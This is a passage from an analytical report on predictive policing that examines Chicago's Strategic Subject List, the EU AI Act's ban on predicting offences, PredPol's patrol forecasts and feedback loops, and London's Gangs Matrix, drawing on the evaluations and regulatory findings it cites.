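Version 1.0 did not estimate who would shoot someone, but the department classed the 426 people on the list as "persons of interest" and let district commanders decide what to do about them. Saunders and colleagues, who evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, interviewed commanders or their executive officers in every district and watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings. Nobody mentioned the list in 69% of the presentations. When senior officers gave advice about the list, it included looking for ways to detain listed people long term.

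Most districts did no more than make contact with listed people. Seven sent officers to find them, ten told officers to approach them if they happened to see them, especially if they were acting suspiciously, and five did some of both. Only one district had its commander or a deputy visit listed people with someone from a non-profit organisation to warn them that they were at heightened risk of being killed.

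The officers had some reason to think of likely victims as possible offenders, because the two groups overlap a great deal. But someone who may be shot over a gambling debt needs different treatment from someone who may shoot a rival, and the score did not distinguish between them. Miles Wernick, who led the research at the Illinois Institute of Technology, compared the method to the way medicine identified smoking as a risk factor for lung cancer. He told The Verge, in remarks that Upturn reproduced, that not every smoker gets cancer but smoking raises the risk dramatically. The comparison is a fair description of version 1.0 as a forecast of victims. However, a doctor who learns that a patient smokes tries to protect the patient, and only one police district had a formal programme to protect people on the list.

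Police and prosecutors later used the scores in enforcement. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), commanders could use a score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders, and from March 2015 officers included scores in arrest reports. The warning visits, which the department had extended under the name Custom Notifications, were meant to help people, but anyone who had received one might face harsher charges if police arrested them again.

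### What listing changed

The department refused to choose at random which high-risk people went on the list, so Saunders and colleagues had to construct a comparison group. They drew it from 17,754 people with an arrest record and at least one first- or second-degree link to a homicide victim. For each of them, the researchers estimated the probability p of being listed, given the person's score, age, arrest history and other characteristics, and then set

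weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

A person with a 50% chance of being listed gets a weight of 1, and a person with a 1% chance gets about 0.01. The weighted group closely resembled the listed people but contained only as much statistical information as 273 individuals. Its average risk score was still lower, at 209 compared with 269 for the listed people, so the researchers adjusted for the score again when they compared outcomes over the following year.

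The evaluation found no sign that the list protected anyone. Listed people had 1.04 times the comparison group's risk of becoming a murder victim and 0.80 times its risk of becoming a shooting victim. Neither figure differs reliably from 1, but the results are too imprecise to rule out a real effect. The standard errors imply that the true ratio for shooting victims could be between about 0.4 and 1.75, so listing might have halved the risk of being shot or raised it substantially.

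Chicago as a whole had about four fewer homicides a month after the list was introduced than its earlier pattern predicted. But when the researchers reran the analysis as if the list had started in one of the six preceding months, they found drops of between 4.1 and 6.3, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

Listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, with an uncertainty range of about 1.2 to 6.7. This estimate is based on the arrests of nine listed people and five people in the comparison group. It was also the only clear difference among the five outcomes tested, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance.

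If the effect is real, one possible explanation is that extra police attention provoked listed people into violence. Saunders and colleagues checked for this by looking at whether the shootings happened after the list was introduced, but they had dates for only five of the nine cases. Four of those five happened afterwards, about the same proportion as among unlisted people.

Alternatively, officers might have arrested more listed people for shootings simply because they had more contact with them. Listed people were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have at least one contact card, the form on which officers record an encounter. The researchers tested this explanation with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. Listing raised police contact by 0.41 on the model's logarithmic scale, and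 contact raised shooting arrests by 0.024, so the effect through contact was about 0.01. The direct effect was 1.06, so extra contact explains almost none of the difference.

Saunders and colleagues favour an explanation that came from the police department itself. After a shooting, officers looked for possible suspects on the list, even though it was meant to identify likely murder victims. This fits the mediation result, because a detective can pick a name from a list without anybody having stopped that person in the street. Another explanation that fits is that the operations unit, which had used its own intelligence to choose among high scorers, picked people it already suspected of violence. Those people would have been more likely to be arrested for shootings even without the list. The researchers did not have the unit's intelligence, so they could not match people on it.

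Saunders and colleagues suggest that the pilot "may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators". That depends on whether the police arrested the right people, and the evaluation used no court records. Jiao's undergraduate thesis at Duke University, *Patrolling the Future* (2020), used court records to compare people on either side of the boundary of the only district with warning visits. It found that people eligible for the list inside the district were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges. People with earlier drug arrests accounted for most of this difference. The thesis found no increase in guilty verdicts and no fall in crime.

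Jiao reads this as a rise in arrests of innocent people, which would be a serious harm. But Jiao treats the list as operating only in that district, while Saunders and colleagues describe commanders in all 22 districts receiving it. The comparison therefore probably measures the effect of the visits, and any policing that went with them, more than that of being listed.

### How much the links revealed

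The predictions behind a list can be accurate even if the list helps nobody. The counts that Saunders and colleagues give for the year after March 2013 allow a rough check of the Strategic Subject List's predictions.

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.70% |
| Arrest record and a link to a victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
| Arrest record, no link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
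| No arrest record | almost 2 million | 85 | about 0.004% |

The paper gives the share of arrestees linked to a murder victim who later became homicide victims themselves as 0.4% in one place and 0.036% in another. The counts support the first figure, and the second looks like a misplaced decimal point. The difference matters because at 0.036%, police would learn almost nothing from such a link. At the correct rate, linked arrestees became homicide victims about 12 times as often as unlinked ones (the paper's rounded percentages would make it 14).

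That is a strong association, and the developers had reason to expect it. They drew on research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos and colleagues on how shootings spread through networks of people arrested together. A shooting may lead to retaliation against the victim's friends, or lead those friends to retaliate, in which case the link itself creates danger. Homophily could produce the same pattern, since people who run similar risks tend to know one another. The difference between these explanations matters little for forecasting, but it matters for prevention. Helping a victim's associates within days could interrupt the violence if it spreads through these links, but there is no special urgency if the associates merely lead similar lives.

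Part of the twelvefold difference may also reflect people's ages and arrest records rather than their friendships. Someone the police arrest often will have more co-arrestees, and so more chances of a link to a victim, than someone they arrest once. The people on the list had an average of 19 previous arrests, compared with 11 among linked arrestees in general, and they were younger. The raw comparison with unlinked arrestees does not adjust for age or arrest record, so it cannot show how much a link adds to what the police could have learned from those two facts.

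The list performed poorly despite the strong association, because homicide is rare. Only three of the 426 people on it became homicide victims, a precision of 0.7%. Chicago had 405 homicides that year, so recall was also 0.7%. Listing every arrestee linked to an earlier victim would have covered at most 67 of the 405 victims and added more than 17,000 people. Most of the victims (253) had been arrested before but had no recorded link to an earlier victim, so improving the curve could not have identified them from co-arrests.

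The scores were far too high. They were supposed to be multiples of the general public's risk, and the average score on the list was 269. About one Chicago resident in 7,000 became a homicide victim that year, so people on the list faced about 50 times the average risk. Three deaths among listed people are too few for a precise comparison, but even nine would have raised the multiple only to about 150. Saunders and colleagues report that listed people were 233 times as likely to become victims as the average resident, but they divided by the rate for people with no criminal record. They also point out that the ranking may matter more to the police than the exact multiple, which is true if the police only need to know whom to visit first.

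### Later versions and the end of the programme

The developers revised the model five times. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, version 5 no longer used co-arrests. It relied mainly on people's own histories, such as how often they had been the victim of a shooting or assault, their age at their latest arrest, and their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs. It also included gang affiliation, which version 6 dropped along with drug arrests. A press article in the AI Incident Database reports that having been the victim of a shooting or assault predicted future gun violence far better than an arrest for domestic violence or weapons possession.

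The developers said that these changes worked. Saunders and colleagues cite the developers' claim that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Of the people on the version 1.0 list, 6.8% were either victims of a shooting or arrested for one within 12 months. Even allowing for the longer period, 29% would be a large improvement. But the 29% figure combines victims with offenders, and police normally identify offenders by arresting them. If officers consulted the list when looking for suspects, the list could have led to some of the arrests that counted as correct predictions.

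Neither the department, RAND, nor anyone else outside the project evaluated versions 2 to 5. When RAND's study of version 1.0 came out, the department announced that it was already using version 5. The published evidence was therefore about a model the police had stopped using, and the only support for the model in use was its developers' own claims.

The programme grew from 426 people to nearly 400,000. Everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, received a score. Somebody with a gunshot wound but no arrest record did not, because the department assigned identification numbers only to people who had been arrested. A fifth of the city's homicide victims in the pilot year had no arrest record, so a model meant to find likely victims would have missed them.

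Wernick's team left out race, gender and geography, according to the article in the AI Incident Database. The list was still racially unbalanced, since the inspector general's office found that the people with scores had the same demographic profile as the people Chicago's police arrested. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties organisation, described them as disproportionately people of color.

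Relying on arrests could also create a feedback loop. If a detective arrested a listed man for a shooting he had not committed, the arrest could raise his score at the next calculation, even if prosecutors dropped the case, because the model did not distinguish between arrests and convictions. Any such loop would have been slow, however, because the department did not recalculate any scores between August 2016 and January 2019. During that time, officers used scores that did not reflect anything that had happened since the last calculation.

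Many police officers misunderstood the scores. In version 5, 16.3% of the people with a score were confirmed gang members. One district commander estimated that about 95% were members or associates, and a district intelligence officer said that everybody with a score was a gang member. The only training material for commanders described version 3, so it still listed co-arrests as an input. Two commanders interviewed by the inspector general's staff knew of no formal training. Senior staff told the inspector general's office that no outside agency had access to the scores, but the county sheriff had been receiving them since 2015, and prosecutors sometimes received them too.

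The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General describes the circumstances but does not give the department's reason. Federal funding had run out a month earlier, the department had no plan to fund the work itself, and the university had not yet handed over the algorithm. The office was already reviewing the models, and the programme had drawn public criticism for years, so pressure may have contributed. But the scores were clearly entrenched, since the department kept using them for three years after a published evaluation found no benefit. The inspector general recommended deleting the scores from police databases, telling commanders and other police staff that the programme had ended, and ensuring that outside agencies could no longer access the scores.

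### The European ban on predicting offences

Saunders and colleagues noted in 2016 that no court had reviewed the use of predictions to single out members of the public for extra police attention. Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has since banned selling, introducing or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment rests "solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on that person's personality traits and characteristics. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, which defines it as any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their behaviour, reliability or movements.

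*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives an example very similar to Chicago's. A police department scores children on their risk of future violent and property offences, and a child's score rises merely because a sibling or friend has a high one. Police then register the children, monitor them and refer them to youth services. The Commission considers such a system likely to be illegal. The system uses label propagation, applied to children instead of accounts, and the example is the guidelines' clearest statement that a person's links to other people are no basis for predicting that person's crimes.

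Because the ban includes the word "solely", a police force could add some other input to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. The guidelines require any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful", which is judged case by case. The Act also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For instance, if police know that two suspects have been discussing weapons purchases in a chat group, they may use AI to analyse the movements of the suspects' cars.

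The ban also leaves out several kinds of prediction. Police may still forecast crime by place, unless they use the forecast for a neighbourhood to score the people who live there. Companies may profile customers to protect their own business, which would cover most of the fraud detection that shops and social networks do. The ban does not cover predictions about administrative offences. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that systems used exclusively for national security, such as a European equivalent of SKYNET, are also exempt. The campaign group Fair Trials, which had led the call for a complete prohibition, described the result as a partial ban.

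The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission published its guidelines two days later. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means. In June 2025 the civil liberties organisation Statewatch reported, in *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital prediction* (2025), that authorities in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain were still using data systems to forecast crime and profile people.

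In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment kept the ban on predicting offences but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include many police tools that escape the ban, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those duties include oversight by trained people who can recognise and override mistakes. Until December 2027, a police force that avoids the ban by adding enough other evidence to a profile does not have to meet the Act's requirements for using it safely.

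Chicago's list shows another way a police force could avoid the article's ban, which covers only predictions that someone will commit an offence. Version 1.0 predicted who would become a victim. A European force that introduced the same model could truthfully say it was designed to protect people, even if detectives later searched the list for suspects. Under the guidelines, the ban concerns crimes that have not yet happened or are in progress, so a detective who searched the list after a shooting might not be making a prohibited prediction either. A court could still find that the force was really using the scores to predict offending. Later versions would be harder to defend because they predicted involvement in a shooting as either the shooter or the victim.

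## Predictive patrols in Oakland: how arrest records feed the next forecast

Unlike Chicago, which scored people, other police departments score places. They use software to forecast where crime will happen and choose which blocks officers should patrol. The best-known product came from PredPol, a company founded in 2012. Almost 60 US cities used it by 2015, according to Jabri (2023) in *Algorithmic Policing*.

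Location is the association-based proxy here. The people on a high-scoring block may have done nothing, but officers arrive expecting crime and look for it among whoever is there. A deputy police chief in Elgin, Illinois, where police had stopped using the prediction software PredPol, called this "policing bias-by-proxy" in The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). The investigation examined PredPol's real forecasts and found that the fewer white residents an area had, the more likely PredPol was to predict crime there.

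### How a recorded crime raises a block's score

PredPol's founders published their formula in a scientific journal. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divide a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and give each box a score, which is the number of crimes they expect there per day:

score = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

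The background rate μ is high where police recorded many crimes over the past year. The other term adds a temporary increase after each crime, where θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off and ω determines how fast the effect fades. A box with a μ of 0.01 normally has one crime every 100 days. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a burglary immediately raises the box's score from 0.01 to 0.03, and a week later the score is still about 0.02. The software puts the 20 highest-scoring boxes on the officers' map.

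The formula comes from seismology, where it describes aftershocks. It suits burglary fairly well, because the same burglars often return to a neighbourhood, or other burglars exploit the same weakness. But *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), citing an article by Haskins, points out that police officers are only in some places, whereas seismographs are everywhere and register an earthquake wherever it happens.

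How much this matters depends on how crimes get into the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. A burglary victim usually calls the police, but someone who buys drugs does not report the purchase. Officers can discover crimes only where they patrol, so if the formula includes discovered incidents, a patrol can raise an area's score and lead to another patrol there.

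### Drug arrests and drug use in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined drug crime in Oakland, California, because health surveys measure drug use without relying on the police. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents who match the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland. They compared these estimates with police records from 2010.

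Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and not white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it picked each area. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all three groups. According to the American Mathematical Society, it was slightly higher among white people, at just over 15%.

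The survey estimates are rough because they apply national data to one city and place drug users at home, although people also use and buy drugs elsewhere. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. The other 35% or so weaken the comparison, since street dealing is probably more concentrated than drug use. Some of the 200-fold gap may therefore reflect where people sell drugs, but the survey provides no evidence that drug crime itself varies nearly that much.

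A more serious objection is that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. The company told Mic (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*) that it left out drug offences because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The company thus largely conceded Lum and Isaac's point about the data but denied that it applied to the product. Lum answered that the argument applies to any model trained on uncorrected police records, and that the US National Institute of Justice had just launched a forecasting competition that included drug crime.

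The disparities so far came entirely from old records. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac ran the year again, adding 20% to the crimes observed in each targeted area to represent what extra officers would find. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other areas grew much larger than in the first run. Because the 20% increase was an assumption, the test doesn't show whether patrols actually record more crime.

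### The loop in two districts

Ensign and colleagues reduce the problem to one police officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows whether the crime was in district A or B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. In proportion to these rates, the officer should spend 52.4% of the time in B, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer will spend all of it there.

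Suppose a department sends out 1,000 patrols a month. It first splits them evenly between districts, then divides them each month in proportion to the crimes that patrols discovered in each district the month before.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
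| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 49 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

In the second month, B has 10% more crime per patrol and also 10% more patrols, so officers find 21% more crime there. The ratio grows by 10% every month. After four years the records contain about 100 times as much crime in B as in A, although the real difference is still 10%.

How fast patrols shift to B depends on how long the department keeps its records in the calculation. In the table, it discards them every month. In the basic urn model, every ball stays in the urn. If that urn starts with ten balls of each colour and crimes turn up at their average rates, B's share of patrols reaches 60% after about 1,400 recorded crimes but 90% only after about 350 billion. The proof is correct, but no city will ever record enough crimes to see the result. If the department used a simple count of the past year's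 crimes, B's share would reach 90% in about 12 years. If it sent every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, it would stop patrolling A in the second month.

The loop can start even when districts have equal crime. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates how the fairness of automated systems changes over time, points out that a brief rise in crime or a single bad forecast can draw in the extra patrols that start it. Old records have the same effect. Ensign and colleagues took the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 and 379 incidents. If drug crime had been equal in both, the basic urn model would have kept sending about 62% of patrols to the first, because the officer would have kept finding crimes in proportion to the patrols each district already received.

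The first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, according to the survey estimates. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days with an urn that lost 1% of its balls each day, and the first district ended up with all the patrols. The same happened when they paired it with a district that had seven recorded incidents but, by the same estimates, nearly two-thirds as much drug use. When they simulated PredPol's actual algorithm for a year, its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right shares.

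### What residents' reports change

These results assume that all records come from patrols. Ensign and colleagues also give a formula for a mixture of patrol records and residents' reports, which come from both districts every day, wherever the officer is. In the example with 10% and 11%, the formula gives the following long-run results.

| Weight on residents' reports | Patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
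| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Reported incidents weaken the feedback loop without removing it, as Ensign and colleagues emphasise. With equal weights, though, the remaining error is only about one percentage point in this example and about three points for the two Oakland districts. They found that PredPol's algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when many of the incidents had been reported. Even so, whether a forecast develops runaway feedback depends mainly on the type of crime. Forecasts of drug possession rely almost entirely on incidents police discover, while forecasts of burglary rely mostly on calls from victims.

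The formula also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is generous. People who distrust the police call them less. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues that simulated forecasts for Bogotá based only on victims' reports. Districts where victims rarely went to the police got too few predicted hotspots, whatever their real crime rate, which would leave residents with too little protection.

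### Discounting what patrols find

In Ensign and colleagues' correction, an officer who discovers a crime draws a second ball and records the crime only if its colour differs from the first ball's. The chance of recording a discovered crime therefore equals the other district's share of the patrols, so the more often police patrol a district, the less likely they are to record each crime they discover there.

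In month 25 of the example, 9.2% of patrols went to A and found about 9 crimes, while 90.8% went to B and found about 100. The department would keep 90.8% of A's records, or 8.4 crimes on average, and 9.2% of B's, or 9.2 crimes. In the kept records, B correctly has 10% more crime than A, and its share of patrols falls to 52.4% the next month. Survey statisticians likewise give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

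A police department could apply this filter to its data without changing the forecasting software. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled at the right shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around them. Residents' reports don't need to be discounted because they don't depend on where the officer went.

To apply the correction, the department would have to mark each record as reported or discovered and keep a log of its patrols. Such logs are scarce. Of the 38 law enforcement agencies covered by The Markup's investigation, only one supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were in the predicted boxes. The correction also assumes that a patrol finds the same share of crime everywhere. If officers search more people per hour in B than in A, they will discover more crime in B even when crime is equal, and the correction will not remove that difference.

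### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, both the algorithm and a human crime analyst chose 20 boxes for each shift, and a random draw determined which map the officers received. Neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds of map. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

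The researchers measured each map's accuracy on days when officers in the Southwest division were following the other map. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the crimes, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's and an expected 1.0% for boxes picked at random. In two districts of Kent, England, where officers received neither map, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, and the analyst's 6.8% and 4.0%. Random boxes would have contained 0.1%. Recorded crime therefore helps predict where the next crime will be.

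These figures measure recall. Precision was very low. The algorithm marked 4,680 boxes in Southwest over those days and only 46 crimes occurred in them, so at least 99% of the boxes had no such crime during the shift. That precision is acceptable for deciding where an officer should spend a spare half-hour, but being in a marked box is a very poor reason to suspect someone. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson described the concern that police would use forecasts to justify more stops.

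Average patrolling was associated with a 7.4% fall in crime on days with the algorithm's map and a 3.5% fall on days with the analysts' map. Only the 7.4% fall was statistically distinguishable from zero, but Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the data are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did.

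Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and the 2015 paper discloses that five of its seven authors held stock in the company. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. Random assignment and uninformed officers make such a trial hard to distort, but all seven researchers had a stake in the outcome.

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to compare arrests. The shares of arrested people who were black, Latino and white were almost identical under the two maps.

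| | Analysts' map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |

Total arrests did not rise either, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 to 326. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, so Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. But they counted recorded crimes of every type, and some of these may be crimes that officers discovered because the map had sent them there. If so, dividing by recorded crime would hide part of the effect they were looking for.

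The black share of arrests inside the boxes was also higher under the algorithm, at 56% compared with 49%. The study's test, which made the comparison within each division, showed that chance could easily explain the difference, but there were too few arrests to rule out a moderate shift.

### Why the trial and the simulations can both be right

The trial compared an algorithm with human analysts who used the same police records. If those records over-represent some neighbourhoods, both maps can be biased to a similar degree and produce similar arrests. Lum and Isaac compared the algorithm's targets with an outside estimate of offending, which can expose a bias that both maps share. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot determine from their study whether the arrests themselves were biased. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe defended their kind of comparison at the National Academies workshop: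 "The comparison point is not no policing." That is the right test for a police chief choosing between an analyst and a program, but it does not address a resident's objection to how the police already choose where to go.

The trial was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. Each division alternated at random between the two maps from day to day, so a crime that officers discovered on one of the algorithm's days went into the records that the analyst consulted the next morning. Any loop would have affected both maps. The forecasts also used crimes that victims mostly report, for which Ensign and colleagues' formula predicts little runaway feedback. The two groups partly agree, since Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism "may be warranted" if forecasts use arrests or offences that officers have discretion to pursue.

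Patrols can even reduce recorded crime. Jabri studied a US jurisdiction of more than a million people where PredPol changed the list of crimes behind its forecasts in November 2019. The software kept computing the old boxes but no longer sent them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar boxes with and without patrols. Patrols reduced serious violent and property crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that the crime moved to neighboring boxes. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence is weaker.

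Whether the loop corrects or reinforces itself therefore depends on the offence. If patrols deter burglary, the block's score falls and officers move elsewhere. If patrols mainly lead to more traffic stops, a forecast that includes traffic offences will send officers back. The forecasts in Jabri's study did not include traffic offences, but patrols still widened racial disparities in arrests. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people without a comparable fall among black people, and there were signs of more traffic arrests of black people. Scoring places can thus have unequal effects even when those effects don't feed into the next forecast.

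Semsar and colleagues tested longer-term behaviour by replaying 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore with 40 or 400 simulated officers. They assumed that each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so two officers detect 75% of the crimes there and three detect 87.5%. Each extra officer adds less than the one before, which should weaken the feedback loop compared with the urn model. In four of their eight settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes, a figure based on national surveys.

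Patrols still became more concentrated, but they also did with traditional hotspot maps, which show where crime has been densest. PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the shares of police sent to black and white neighbourhoods. In some settings the extra officers went to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

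Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster than hotspot policing, but their detailed results are more mixed. In five settings, the racial gap in police shares changed fastest under a hotspot map based on one month of crime, while a map based on a year of crime usually produced one of the slowest changes. This fits the urn model, where discarding old records speeds up the feedback loop. The simulation also treats recorded crimes as the true ones and leaves out deterrence, so it cannot show whether real patrols would produce the same drift. None of these studies follows one department's forecasts, patrols and discoveries for several years, which would test this directly.

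### Where the software is still in use

Los Angeles has stopped using PredPol. The company later renamed itself Geolitica, and The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that it was closing and that its customers were moving to SoundThinking, a larger police technology company. SoundThinking said it would use some of Geolitica's algorithms but had not bought its crime prediction code. It had acquired another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018. Slides from the National Academies workshop list SoundThinking's patrol tool, ResourceRouter, as in operation, and SoundThinking (2026) still advertises it to police.

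Officers may not follow the software's forecasts even when their department has it. Officials in Plainfield, New Jersey, told The Markup that they had never used Geolitica's forecasts to direct patrols. If so, the forecasts could not have influenced the town's crime records. Ferguson told the workshop that predictive analytics are now a common part of everyday police systems, so forecasting elsewhere may be harder to notice than it was under PredPol's name.

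## Gang lists in London and the US deportation scorecard

A gang list names people whom the police believe to be gang members. Officers can rarely observe membership directly, so they often infer it from whom someone associates with. Officers use a patrol forecast to decide which block to patrol for a shift, but a gang label stays with a person, and the police can share it with schools, landlords and immigration officials.

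### How people got onto London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots. Each of the 32 boroughs kept its own list, and the force combined them. According to the Metropolitan Police, officers could add someone identified as a gang member if reliable intelligence from more than one source (police, partner agencies or the community) supported this. Each person then received a harm score based on evidence of violence and weapons offences, and on intelligence about whether they had access to weapons, were involved in gang violence or were at risk from it. The score placed them in a red, amber or green band, with green the lowest.

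Requiring two sources is a good rule if the sources are independent. But suppose officers stop a car and record the names of the four teenagers in it, and a youth worker later mentions that one passenger spends time with the driver. The police now have two reports about the passenger, but both establish only that he knows the driver. Oliver Feeley-Sprague of Amnesty International described such car stops in Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*, which also reports that police used people's networks of associates as corroboration.

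Victims could end up on the list too. In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued an enforcement notice against the force. SCL's *Met Police's use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018) quotes the notice at length. At least some officers presumed that anyone who had been the victim of more than one gang-related crime had gang associations. The scoring guidance also counted being a victim of gang violence as part of a person's crime history, so being attacked could raise a person's score, as it could in later versions of Chicago's list. The ICO accepted that the officers' presumption was sometimes right, but objected that the list did not record when someone was there mainly as a victim.

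Amnesty found that 40% of the people on the Matrix had a harm score of zero, meaning that the police had no record of them being involved in a violent offence. A review for the mayor put the figure at 38% (Mayor of London, *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review*, 2018). So many zeros are hard to justify because the force's own operating model required people to reach a threshold score. A zero did not prove that the police had listed the wrong person, though, since a gang member may have no record of violence. Amnesty also found that 75% of listed people had been victims of violence, but we cannot tell from that figure how many were listed for that reason.

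### What the Matrix got right

The BBC's *Met Police's gangs database shared victims' data* reports that the list held about 3,400 people, or roughly one Londoner in 2,600. Yet it included a fifth of the city's murder victims in the first nine months of 2018 and almost half of the suspects charged in connection with 100 killings. The suspect figure may be inflated because detectives could have looked for suspects on the list, as they apparently did in Chicago, but this would not affect the victim figure. If there were about 100 murders in those nine months, around 20 people on the list were killed, or 0.6% of it. As in Chicago, being listed was very strongly associated with murder, but nearly everyone on the list survived.

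The *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022), by the mayor's policing office (MOPAC), modelled inclusion on the list and found that offending history was the strongest predictor, particularly robbery, group offending, repeat offending and more harmful crimes. Association was therefore not the main route onto this list either. Age and sex also predicted inclusion, and ethnicity was a smaller but statistically significant predictor. About 80% of the people on the Matrix were black, a higher share than among the suspects and victims of recorded violence. The gap was narrower for more serious offences but did not disappear.

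The Metropolitan Police's main evidence that the Matrix worked came from about 7,000 people who had been on it. They received more and more convictions, cautions and warnings before police listed them, far fewer while they were on the list, and fewer still after they left. They also became victims of crime less often. The force inferred that the Matrix "saves lives".

That inference is weak without a comparison group. Police tend to list people when their offending is at its worst, so it would probably have fallen anyway. About a third of listed people were in custody at any given time, where they had few chances to offend on the street. People also commit fewer crimes as they get older. Awate Suleiman, a musician who later took the force to court, said the mayor's researchers claimed to have allowed for ageing, but this adjustment would not deal with the other two explanations. Researchers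 in Chicago did construct a comparison group and found no sign that listing protected anyone.

### Who received the list

The ICO found that the police had shared the unredacted list with a wide range of public and private bodies. Computer Weekly says the recipients included the Border Agency, prosecutors, housing associations, councils, schools and job centres. The BBC describes this as part of an "Al Capone" approach, in which agencies disrupt gang members by pursuing them for lesser matters. That tactic might be reasonable against a violent offender who is hard to convict, but the recipients could not tell which names belonged to repeat victims or mere associates, so a housing officer might treat a stabbing victim as a gang member.

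Sharing the list also meant the police could no longer control who saw it. Local Government Lawyer reported that in January 2017 a Newham Council employee emailed the details of 203 people to 44 recipients, and that the ICO later fined the council £145,000. Between May and September that year, rival gang members obtained photographs of the list through Snapchat, according to the Newham Recorder. The leaked details included home addresses and the gang the police thought each person belonged to. Someone listed in error could now face violence from that gang's rivals.

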